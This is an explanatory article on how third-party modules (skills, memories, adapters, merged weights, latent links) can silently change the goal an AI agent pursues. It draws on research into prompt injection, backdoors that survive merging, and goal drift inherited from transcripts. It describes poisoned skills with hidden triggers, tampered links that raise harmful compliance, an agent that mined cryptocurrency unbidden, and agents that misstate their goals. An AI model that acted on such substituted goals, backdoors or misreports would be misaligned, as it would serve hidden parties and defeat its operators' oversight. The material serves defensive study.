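# Latent goal substitution in AI agents assembled from untrusted modules

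## What is latent goal substitution?

Latent goal substitution occurs when parts added to an AI agent change the goal it in effect pursues, and ordinary use and testing do not reveal the change. An AI agent here is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps with little supervision. Few agents now come from a single maker. A company may take the model from one supplier and the program that runs it from another, then add instructions, data connections and helper agents made by people it has never heard of. One of those additions can make the whole agent pursue a goal that nobody assigned, while the agent still appears to do its job. The phrase is a description, not an established term. Most of the literature uses the terms goal hijacking, goal drift or supply-chain attack, which overlap with the problem but do not quite match it.

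### The parts of an agent

The base model is the trained language model at the centre of the agent, which reads text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that, on its own, the model answers one prompt and stops, and retains nothing between calls. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness or the scaffold, lets it act by running a loop, which *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) describes. At each turn, the model receives the context, which is all the text available to it at that moment, and produces a response, the name of a tool and the arguments for that tool. The program runs the tool and adds the response, the call and the result to the end of the context, which the model reads at the next turn. Anyone who can add text to the context therefore has some influence over what the agent does next.

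Much of the text comes from modules. A module is anything added to the base model that shapes what the agent does. The kind that has spread fastest is the skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, devised the format and released it as an open standard, which is documented on the standard's own site, Agent Skills. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that when a session starts, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its standing instructions, so even an unused skill adds a line or two to every session. The agent reads a skill's full text only if the task seems to call for it. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Agent Skills*, puts the description at about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the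 instructions at under 5,000. The agent runs a skill's scripts and sees only their output, so the model may run code that it has never read.

Anthropic ships some skills for office documents, and users and organisations write their own. Anthropic's *Introducing Agent Skills* also mentions a directory of skills built by partner companies. Anyone can also install skills written by strangers from registries, which are public sites such as ClawHub. People install skills because they can help agents succeed at tasks. *SoK*, a survey of skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark in which carefully prepared skills raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average.

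The other modules reach the agent by different routes:

- A tool server is a program, often in another company's hands, that offers the agent functions such as searching a catalogue or sending a payment. Its descriptions and its results both enter the context.
- A memory holds notes from earlier sessions, which the surrounding program puts back into the context when they look relevant. The agent writes most of these itself, so the indirect suppliers are the authors of everything it has read.
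- An adapter is a small set of weight changes, trained separately, that is added to a base model. It comes from whoever trained it.
- A subagent is another agent that takes over part of the task. It works in a context of its own, which the main agent neither reads nor writes, and hands back a result.

*Agentao* (2026), which describes a program for running such agents, notes that memory, skills, plug-ins and subagents widen the agent's authority as well as its context. They also make the agent hard to inventory. In ordinary software, developers declare the outside libraries they use and can check them before release. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents at run time, contrasts this with an AI travel agent that searches for hotels in Berlin, finds a blog post about a corporate discount, and downloads the code library that the post recommends. No one had vetted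 the post or the library, because no one knew when the agent was deployed that it would use them. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) rates a skill as only partly verifiable before use, whereas a reviewer can check a simple tool against its formal specification.

The same model can behave very differently with different prompts, tools and memories. Anthropic notes that when engineers evaluate "an agent", they are evaluating the model and the surrounding program together. Likewise, any goal we attribute to an agent is a goal of the whole assembly.

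### A purchasing agent and its two goals

Suppose a company uses an agent to buy office equipment and instructs it to find the best supplier for each order on price, quality and delivery time. The agent has a tool server for supplier catalogues, a memory of past orders and a handful of skills. An employee adds another skill from a registry, advertised as laying out competing quotes in a table. The skill does this well, but it also contains advice to raise supplier B's score whenever the offers are close. B is a real firm with decent goods. The chairs arrive, the price is within budget, and nobody complains.

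The assigned goal is what the user and the operator asked the agent to achieve, here, to find the best supplier for each order. The effective objective is the goal that best predicts what the assembled agent does, whatever its instructions were. Before the new skill was added, the two were roughly the same. Afterwards, "find the best supplier, and send close calls to B" predicts the orders better than "find the best supplier" does.

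These definitions don't depend on what happens inside the model. Suppose the fault lay instead in the tool server, which overstated B's reliability. The model would still be looking for the best supplier, but the false data would lead the assembled agent to steer money to B. That counts as substitution under the definition used here. Someone who reserves the word "goal" for an inner state of the model will dislike this, but the company loses the same money either way. A preference for B is not wrong in itself. If the company had a framework contract with B and wrote a skill to favour it, the preference would belong to the assigned goal, even if the skill contained word for word the same advice. The registry skill is a compromised module, one that serves an end other than its advertised one, because neither the user nor the operator asked for that end.

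### The with-and-without test

The idea that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a score. It models how an agent pursuing a candidate goal would choose at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, assuming otherwise random behaviour, and picks the level that best fits the observed choices. The score is the average log-probability of those choices under the best-fitting model, minus their average log-probability under random guessing. In the paper's example, a mouse can turn towards some cheese or away from it. If it turns towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model scores −0.50 and guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse gets 0.19.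 A mouse that always turns towards the cheese gets 0.69, and one that turns at random gets zero.

This idea can be applied to an assembled agent by holding the base model and the requests fixed and comparing the agent's behaviour as the installed set varies. The installed set is all the modules available to the agent in one session. Substitution has occurred if another goal predicts the behaviour better than the assigned goal does with the set, but not without it. Suppose the purchasing agent handles forty orders on which A and B make equally good offers. B wins twenty of them without the table-making skill and thirty-eight with it. "Find the best supplier" predicts these choices no better than a coin toss in either condition. "Send close calls to B" also does no better than a coin toss without the skill, but with the skill it gains about 0.49 per order over the coin toss, out of a possible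 0.69. If B had won thirty-eight times in both conditions, the cause would be something other than the skill, perhaps the base model.

Researchers have run matched comparisons of this kind, though on simpler questions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that had to move through small mazes to a goal square. One test compared a maze that had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them with an identical maze without the key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, yet it reached the goal only slightly less often with the key present (71.4% of runs) than without it (75.5%). In another maze, where the key also opened nothing, the agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs and still collected the key in 17%. The key was part of the maze, not a module, and there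 was no attack, but the experiment shows that a success rate can reveal little about what else attracts an agent. In security research, *Convergent Detour Hijacking* (2026) defines an attack on skill-based agents using paired runs with and without an added skill. The task outcome is the same in both, and the added skill's effect appears only in the extra work the agent does along the way.

A difference between the two conditions does not by itself prove goal substitution, because good modules are also supposed to change behaviour. An agent that loses its quote-comparing skill, for example, may just make worse purchases. The scoring method partly allows for this because it fits a level of competence along with the goal, so clumsy buying lowers the score for "best supplier" without raising the score for "favour B". A fairer control, where one exists, is a clean skill that does the same job.

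The result also depends on what the tester records. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure is misleadingly low if an agent steers towards a variable nobody measured. A tester who logs prices and delivery times but not the winning firm would miss any steering towards B. The opposite mistake is to allow any goal as a candidate, because any record of behaviour fits some contrived goal perfectly. Candidates have to be simple, or concern outcomes in the world rather than the agent's own moves. It also helps to intervene by giving B's offer to A and checking whether the orders follow the offer or the firm's name.

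Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, since each one measures only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. They ask, for example, how one would tell the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within a certain time. For the purchasing agent, "favour B", "favour whoever pays the skill's author" and "favour firms in B's home town" may all predict the same forty orders. This objection seems right, and it limits what the test can show. But it weakens the claim that the agent now has a particular goal more than the claim that adding the skill moved its behaviour away from the assigned one. The second claim is comparative, and it is mostly what a company needs to know when deciding whether to uninstall the skill.

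### Two ways to stay hidden

Some substitutions stay dormant until a particular condition is met. The skill might favour B only on orders above a certain sum, or only in the last week of a quarter, and behave correctly the rest of the time. Yang and colleagues describe tools that perform their advertised function under normal conditions but carry hidden logic that a particular context triggers. The with-and-without test can detect such a substitution only if some of its requests meet the condition. If none do, the results look alike with and without the skill, and the tester learns only how the skill behaves when the condition is not met.

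Other substituted goals are active all the time and are hard to notice because the agent still completes its task. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent says at the end of a task from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may announce a booking, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. The purchasing agent passes this sensible check because the order exists and the goods are fine. The substitution shows up as a pattern when many orders are compared with what the same agent would have done without the skill. The paired comparison is good at detecting this, provided someone has a reason to run it.

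### Neighbouring problems

A module can carry ordinary malware without changing the agent's goal. Jiang and colleagues recount that in the ClawHavoc campaign, nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered an agent marketplace and stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If one of a purchasing agent's skills contains a script that steals passwords, the agent may still choose the right supplier every time. The distinction between malware and a changed goal is less clear when the skill's written instructions, rather than a script, get the model itself to steal. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counts adding a secondary goal, such as slipping advertisements into a summary, as goal hijacking. On that reading, the theft has become one of the agent's goals.

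Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as material but obeys as an instruction. A one-off injection, such as one in a supplier's web page, affects the current task and usually ends with the session, whereas an installed module persists across sessions. *AgentLAB* (2026) includes a test case much like the purchasing example, in which a shopping agent told to buy cheaply reads product descriptions that gradually steer it towards a brand. This alone is injection, but if the agent records the brand's merits in its memory, the influence becomes part of the installed set and then meets the definition of substitution.

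Misalignment from training is in the base model before anyone adds a module. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened an outbound connection through the company's firewall and used its processors to mine cryptocurrency, a goal no one had set. If an unwanted goal comes from training, it should persist after the modules are removed, and fixing it means retraining or replacing the model. A substituted goal disappears when the module that caused it is removed. The two can mix, since a disposition left over from training might appear only when a particular skill is added. The test result would then indicate substitution and be correct about what changed, but it would not show that the skill's author was to blame.

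Adapters are hard to classify. An adapter is produced by training and changes the numbers the model computes with, so in one sense any goal it carries was learned in training. But someone else did that training elsewhere, and the goal enters this agent when its builder adds the adapter to a base model that nobody has retrained. Yang and colleagues mention agents that performed normally on their tasks despite having a backdoor (behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition) in the underlying model. An adapter could introduce the same kind of backdoor. Adapters are grouped with the other modules here for the practical reason that the builder can remove one and run the requests again. With a merged model, which blends the weights of several models into one, the builder can do this only if they have kept the original.

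The established terms do not follow these distinctions. Goal hijacking usually means that the attacker's task displaces the user's. *RouteGuard* (2026), for example, uses the term for poisoned skills that make the agent stop following the original task, whereas the purchasing agent continues with its own. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses a term closer in wording, "goal hijacking via subgoal substitution", for cases where a false intermediate result leads the agent to revise its understanding of the task.

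*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, defines goal drift as a tendency to deviate from the original objective over time. Goal drift needs no attacker, but it can still pass from one agent to another. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models were largely steady in a simulated stock-trading task, but many of them drifted when they had to continue from a weaker agent's transcript, which is similar to a memory module.

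Finally, the term "supply-chain attack" describes how an attack gets in without specifying its effect. The security non-profit OWASP has separate entries for "Agent Goal Hijack", supply-chain vulnerabilities and memory poisoning in its list of risks for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes "Agent Goal Hijack" as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decision path. The table-making skill would fall under "Agent Goal Hijack" because of what it does, and under supply-chain vulnerabilities because of how it got in.

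## How can one added module change what an agent pursues?

The table-making skill made the agent favor supplier B in close decisions, although nobody had retrained the base model. This is possible because an agent's next action depends not only on the base model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, but also on the instructions in its context and the record of what it has done so far. If a builder attaches an adapter, merges in another model or wires two models together, the action also depends on weights that someone else produced. A module can act through the instructions, the record or these added weights.

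### Instructions

A skill can influence an agent as soon as the agent loads its text. *Convergent Detour Hijacking* notes that the instructions can reshape the agent's plan even if the skill's code never runs. A skill with no script can therefore change what the agent pursues. *MMSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of compromised skills, relies on this. Its attacker may rewrite a skill's instructions and teaching images, but not the scripts, the base model, the user's request or the program that runs the agent. In four of the benchmark's five kinds of harm (leaking data, contaminating files, gaining extra permissions and securing a lasting foothold), the attacker aims to leave the user's deliverable intact.

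A skill could change what the purchasing agent pursues in several ways. It might restate the agent's purpose, describing purchasing as maintaining a steady relationship with a preferred supplier. It might keep the purpose but reorder the priorities, so that delivery record outranks price. Or it might redefine success, so that an order counts as finished only when it passes a quality checklist that B's products satisfy. The checklist is probably the hardest to object to, because people install skills to get checklists.

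A model has difficulty recognizing that these words came from a stranger and giving them less weight than the user's, because all the text reaches it in the same form. A language model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, using a fixed lookup table. The word "order" gets the same vector whether the user typed it or a downloaded skill contained it. In later layers, the model updates the vector at each position with a weighted sum over the positions before it. The stranger's text is therefore included in the same sums that determine the next tool call.

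Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose a detector must guess, from the model's internal vectors alone, whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, and both are equally likely. The lowest error rate it can achieve is

½ (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of vectors. TV is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector is still wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that training covers finitely many examples, while there are unlimited ways to encode the same content. They conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions about tools, refusals and memory depend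 only on what untrusted text means, and never on how someone has encoded it.

The theorem has three limits. The overlap is obvious for single words, but Pant and colleagues assume it without proving it in the deeper layers, where the model has been able to use the surrounding text. The theorem also rules out a guarantee without establishing a failure rate, which could be one in twenty or one in a billion. Finally, it does not apply to systems that enforce the separation by design, for example by having a program outside the model make decisions about tools.

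Even if the property that Pant and colleagues prove unattainable could be achieved, it would not have protected the purchasing agent from the skill, because it allows the meaning of untrusted text to affect decisions. The skill's advice to favour B is in plain English and works through its meaning, without any unusual encoding.

Developers' main remedy is to use special markers to show which parts of the context come from the operator, the user, the model's own reasoning or a tool, and to train the model to rank these sources. Operators outrank users, and the model should treat a tool's output as information rather than as commands. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

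In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how role markers affect models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the classifier gave the passages of model reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. That figure was 83% with no markers and 85% when the entire conversation was marked as user text. In the last case, the classifier gave the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text. The model's internal representation of who was speaking therefore depended mainly on the style of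 the text and very little on the markers.

Training in instruction priority gives models some resistance to injected commands. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary command to leak a file of secrets in a web page that an agent had to summarise, the models obeyed at most 2% of the time, except for one small open model, which obeyed 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to models recognising familiar attacks, noting that human testers still get close to 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Their data fit that explanation. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the injected text registered least strongly as the role it imitated, and 70% where it registered most strongly. This is a correlation, but the classifier takes its reading before the model produces a word, so the reading is not just a by-product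 of the answer.

Skills make the ranking even harder to apply, because their text is meant to be followed as instructions. When the agent opens a skill file, the contents count as tool output, yet the agent is supposed to do what they say. A model that refused all commands in files couldn't use skills, and one that accepted them all would follow the bad ones too. Even if the model knew exactly where each sentence came from, it would still need to know how much authority a skill's author has. Someone who writes a table-making skill may reasonably decide the column order, but role labels don't establish whether that person may also decide what counts as a close call.

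A ranking also helps only when two instructions conflict. If a skill tells the agent to disregard the user, the conflict is obvious, and a well-trained model should follow the user. The table-making skill creates no such conflict, because the company never said what to do when two offers are close. A sufficiently capable model might infer that "find the best supplier" rules out favouritism, but it cannot tell from the skill's text whether the company has a framework contract that makes the preference for B legitimate. Better priority training should therefore help a good deal against skills that override the user, and much less against skills that fill in what the user left unsaid.

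### Records

A skill's influence can outlast its use if the agent writes something down. In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026), an agent creates a project note while following one skill and reads it later while following another.

A record does not have to contain an instruction to have this effect. Language models learn by continuing text, and a long run of similar steps in the context tends to make another similar step more likely. If the purchasing agent's memory lists forty close decisions and B won thirty-eight of them, the list looks like company policy, and it will still look that way after the employee has deleted the skill.

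Arike and colleagues measured this kind of drift in 2025 with a simulated stock-trading task. They gave an agent the role of portfolio manager, with standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step represented one quarter, in which the agent received prices and other news and bought or sold shares. The researchers had sorted the shares into two groups, one for each goal, so that serving one goal meant neglecting the other. Their main drift score compares two runs of the same agent. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into goal-serving shares in an undisturbed run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 means complete drift.

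In one version, the agent faced thirty quarters of pressure from news of the fund's troubles, emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and, once it had begun to drift, approving coverage of its new direction. No message instructed it to change its goal. All four models drifted when the standing instructions only stated the goal, with drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal. Under the profit goal, the stronger models drifted more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller model from each family scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

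Drift fell significantly for every model when the researchers told the agent that the stated goal was its only goal and that it should ignore the competing one. At least part of the original drift was therefore a response to vague instructions. A human manager told to maximise profits might also compromise a little when the fund's own stakeholders complained about pollution.

Another version of the experiment is closer to how a memory affects an agent. The agent first pursued the opposite goal for up to 64 quarters as a temporary means to its real one, then had to switch back. All runs used the explicit kind of instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, even after it had pursued the temporary goal for more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models drifted more by failing to sell their old holdings than by buying the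 wrong shares.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether agents drifted because the goal was too far back in the text. They replaced the temporary phase with one token repeated to the same length, and drift fell sharply in nearly every case, which suggests that distance alone explains little. In another test, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's past replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, as one would expect if agents imitate their own past replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

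In a smaller experiment, models continued one another's transcripts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never bought the wrong shares when continuing its own transcript, but sometimes did when continuing GPT-4o mini's. *Inherited Goal Drift*, which Menon, Saebo and colleagues published in March 2026, focused on this effect and tested for it in newer models.

Menon and colleagues began with the original pressure test, using the profit goal and even more explicit instructions. Over thirty quarters, only GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, drifted. The other models showed only small fluctuations. They then took one thirty-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten more quarters, still under instructions to pursue profit.

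| Model taking over from GPT-4o mini | What happened in the next ten quarters |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B; Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard) | Adopted the drift and generally increased it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning versions) | Usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it |
| GPT-5-mini; GPT-5.1 | Consistently returned to the assigned goal |

After a 32-quarter version of the temporary-goal task, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. This is close to an ideal with-and-without comparison, since the model and its instructions stay fixed and only the inherited record differs. Its main weakness is that the pressure-test result comes from a single source transcript, so it doesn't show how much the choice of transcript matters.

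The way these models failed is also open to interpretation. After the 32-quarter task, most of them invested each new budget in profitable shares but left the old environmental holdings unsold. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, because the instructions explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, existing holdings included, and the same models had done so in other settings. One could equally say the models pursued the right goal clumsily. The fund's money stays in the wrong place either way, but a better checklist might help a clumsy agent more than one whose objective has changed.

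Another experiment shows more directly that a record can outweigh an instruction. After an agent had pursued profit for fifteen quarters, the researchers changed its standing instructions to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a strong ability to switch, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably and immediately. A company that rewrites an agent's instructions but leaves its memory in place may therefore fail to correct the agent.

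An agent's ability to choose between conflicting instructions appears to be different from its ability to resist the influence of its own history. Menon and colleagues tested the first by giving agents a profit goal in the standing instructions and a contradictory emissions goal in the user's message. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the standing instructions in every run, which fits their steadiness elsewhere. But Qwen3-235B, which did next best, was one of the models that drifted most readily. The Gemini models nearly always followed the user, even though they had switched goals without trouble when the standing instructions changed.

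The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to rank by medical need. When the newer models took over from a drifted GPT-4o mini in this simulation, only Qwen3-235B retained notable drift in the pressure test, and only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully in the temporary-goal test. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. The length of the simulations and the models' existing biases about who should be treated first may also contribute to the difference.

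Newer models have since replaced all of those in both studies, so the individual rankings are out of date. The comparison between the two conditions is still useful because it shows that a model can appear immune to pressure and still adopt a bad direction from an inherited record. It is less clear how far this applies to real memory modules, which usually supply short notes rather than the complete transcripts used in these experiments. Notes contain fewer examples to imitate, but they may also omit the context a model would need to recognize that an earlier decision was odd.

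### Weights

Adapters and merged models leave no text in the context. Merging has become a common way to build models because it combines the skills of several specialised models without further training. Song and Zheng (2026) note in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that merged models have topped public leaderboards and that ready-made toolkits let people without deep expertise use the technique.

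Most methods use a version of the same formula. Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model and θᵢ the weights after contributor i has trained it further. The contributor's change is the difference τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, and the merged model is

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ,

where each λ sets how much of that contributor's change to include. Plain averaging sets every λ to 1/n. Another popular method, task arithmetic, sets every λ to a fixed value such as 0.3. Attaching a single adapter at full strength is the case with one contributor and λ equal to 1, so nothing dilutes it.

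Song and Zheng explain that adding up models' weights gives a working model only when the models share a starting point. Models that begin from the same base and receive modest further training stay close together, in a region where weights between those of two good models also give a good model. If two models start from different random numbers, their internal units end up in unrelated orders, and averaging their weights usually produces nonsense. The closeness that lets a contributor's useful skill survive merging also lets anything else that contributor trained in survive.

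The merging formula does not distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, by Hammoud and colleagues (2024), was an early demonstration that popular methods for merging language models pass on a contributing model's poor safety behaviour along with its expertise. *BadMerging* (2024) showed that one contributing model with a backdoor could compromise the whole merged model. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) reported that a backdoor passes through merging much as other learned capabilities do.

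Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, measured this in image classifiers. They merged two backdoored models with four clean ones, each trained for a different task. The best merging method available to them preserved the useful skills well, but the backdoor still worked more than 70% of the time on the compromised models' tasks and more than 35% of the time averaged over all six tasks. It also became more effective on the clean models' tasks. They attribute this to weights that several tasks share, where a change from one model also affects how the merged model performs the other tasks.

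Merging can also weaken backdoors. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed it as a defense and found that it cut backdoors' success rate by about 75% on average. In one test, they merged a clean model that classified the sentiment of film reviews with five others, each with a different backdoor. The average success rate of the backdoors fell from 95.0% to 23.1%. Little of the effect remained, because a model with no backdoor scores 18.4% on this measure by making some of the same mistakes by accident. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%. Merging only the five compromised models worked nearly as well.

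Differences in set-up probably explain most of the apparent contradiction between these results. In each test, Arora and colleagues merged models that had all learned the same task. When six models are merged, each contributes a sixth of its change. All six changes include the ability to judge sentiment, so that ability keeps its full strength, but each backdoor is in only one model and shrinks to a sixth. In the image experiment, every model had learned a different task, so each wanted skill was also in only one model. Preserving those skills requires larger values of λ, which also preserve a backdoor. The same problem applies to builders who merge a coding model with a legal model and a medical one. Arora and colleagues also tested backdoors that were not designed with merging in mind, whereas *BadMerging* considers an attacker who expects it.

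Dilution can also weaken desirable training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed the weights of two chat models with those of their base models, and scores on a test of toxic output moved back towards the less safe level of the base models. Merging does not always have this effect. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five specialised models in all ten possible pairs, and compliance with plainly harmful requests stayed near zero. If every model in a merge has the safety training, averaging preserves it, for the same reason that it preserved the ability to judge sentiment.

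The backdoor experiments mostly use classifiers that give one wrong answer when a particular signal appears. Steering an agent through a long task takes more than one wrong answer. A preference for supplier B would probably survive merging, as other learned behaviour does, but these experiments do not test that directly.

*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer, September 2026) examines a case closer to assembled agents, in which models pass each other internal vectors instead of written messages. This saves the work of writing and reading messages. But different models represent information differently, so a builder trains a small link to translate one model's vectors into a form that the next can use. Only the link changes, while every agent's own weights stay frozen.

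The researchers built three such systems from small open models: a pair, a chain of three, and two experts that report to a summariser. They trained the links on harmless mathematics problems. They compared each system with a version in which the same agents exchanged text, using four sets of harmful requests and scoring compliance from 0 to 100.

| System | Harmful compliance with text messages | With links trained on harmless data |
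|---|---|---|
| Pair | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Chain of three | 3.2 | 31.7 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 |

No attack was involved. The links also cut token use by 30% to 53% and improved accuracy on mathematics and science questions in five of six comparisons, so a builder who checked only token use and accuracy would have adopted them.

Huzaifa and colleagues traced much of the effect to the first words of the answer. The receiving model in the pair began its reply to a harmful request with a refusal with probability 0.84 when it read text, but only 0.29 when it received vectors through the link. Forcing the reply to begin with "No" lowered the compliance score from 31.1 to 3.7. The model evidently could still refuse, but the link had made it less likely to start a refusal. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this happened because the training rewarded the links for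 getting questions answered and never for preserving a refusal.

Deliberate tampering had a much larger effect. Averaged over the three systems, the score was 27.9 after harmless training and 76.9 when the researchers optimised the links for harm. In the system with two experts, the score reached 95.9 while accuracy on both sets of ordinary questions went up. Tampering with one link was often enough to produce a high score. In the chain of three, tampering with only the final link gave a score of 70.0, slightly more than tampering with both links.

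Retraining the compromised links, again without changing the agents, lowered the average score across all the attacks from 70.3 to 4.8. The harmlessly trained links averaged 27.9 and text averaged 6.7, although the repaired links remained slightly worse than text in the pair and the chain. Mathematics accuracy returned to its earlier level on average, while accuracy on the science questions was 33.6%, compared with 36.4% for the original links. The tests did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they did not measure whether the repaired systems refuse too much.

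Willingness to help with harmful requests is not the same as pursuing a new goal, and these models are far smaller than the ones that run commercial agents. Still, the experiment shows that a system can fail safety tests that each of its models passed, even if nobody has altered those models since.

### Persistence, visibility and removal

The routes differ in how long a change lasts. A skill's instructions apply only in sessions where the agent loads them, and stop when someone uninstalls the skill. A record stays until someone deletes or overwrites it, and each session can add entries that continue the same pattern. An adapter or a merged model takes part in every computation, even when the task is unrelated to it. A backdoor in the weights is always present, though it may produce no visible effect for months.

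Instructions are the easiest kind of module to inspect, since anyone can open the file. That does not mean a reader would recognise a biased checklist as biased, or that any check could find a substituted goal in advance. Records are readable too, but there are far more of them, and the fault may lie in a pattern across many entries that each look fine alone. Asking the agent about its goals is not a dependable alternative. Arike and colleagues found that agents' statements about their goals tracked their drift closely, but in *Inherited Goal Drift* agents often described the right goal while their investments departed from it. A person cannot read weights or links, and testing the model on ordinary work reveals little about a backdoor, as *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) points out.

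Removing a skill is simple in the narrow sense that the builder only has to delete a folder. The builder can also remove an adapter cleanly if they kept it as a separate file. A builder who has not kept the original of a merged model can still subtract the bad contributor's change, but only with an exact copy of that change. The builder can switch a link back to text messages, which are slower, or retrain it if they have the means and know what to train against.

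Records are the awkward case because it is hard to remove only the tainted ones. Wiping the purchasing agent's whole memory is easy and would remove the pattern in favour of B, but it would also remove everything useful the agent has learned about late deliveries and faulty chairs. Deleting only the tainted entries requires knowing which orders the skill influenced, and the log looks the same whether a close call went to B for good reasons or because of the skill. Some records are also outside the agent. If the company's supplier list, open contracts and staff habits have come to favour B, the next agent will treat them as facts about the company, even if it starts with an empty memory and no skills.

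## Can modules that are each safe make an unsafe agent?

An agent can be unsafe even if a company has perfectly vetted each module before installing it. Most of the faults described so far had a single source, such as a biased skill, a tainted memory or a tampered link, but faults can also come from a combination of modules. Two modules may together let an agent do something that neither allows alone, and several mild preferences may add up to a choice that none of them would have produced.

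### Capabilities that are harmless apart

Suppose one of the purchasing agent's skills can read the company's private files but cannot contact anyone, and another can message suppliers but cannot open files. Neither skill alone can leak the company's price limits to supplier B, but an agent with both can.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) turns this observation into a theorem. It describes an agent by its starting capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule specifies the capabilities it requires and the new ones the agent gains once it has them all. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), contains everything the agent can reach by starting with A and applying the rules until they add nothing new. A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden capability.

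The theorem is that two sets can each be safe while their union is unsafe. The proof needs only three capabilities: reading files (r), sending messages (s) and leaking data (x). Leaking is forbidden, and the only rule is that r and s together give x. Then

cl({r}) = {r}, cl({s}) = {s}, but cl({r, s}) = {r, s, x}.

The union of the two safe sets can be unsafe only because the rule has two requirements. If every rule had just one, any unsafe capability reachable from the union would trace back through a chain of single steps to one starting capability. That capability belongs to one of the two original sets, so that set would already have been unsafe. A diagram with arrows from one capability to another therefore cannot show the problem unless it has an artificial node for "r and s together", as Spera acknowledges.

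Spera found joint requirements in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks, so the theorem's condition occurs in ordinary work. Most of these requirements are presumably harmless, like needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary.

Despite the theorem, a program that has the rules can check the whole installed set for unsafe combinations by computing its closure, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list. Checking each module separately does not establish that the whole set is safe.

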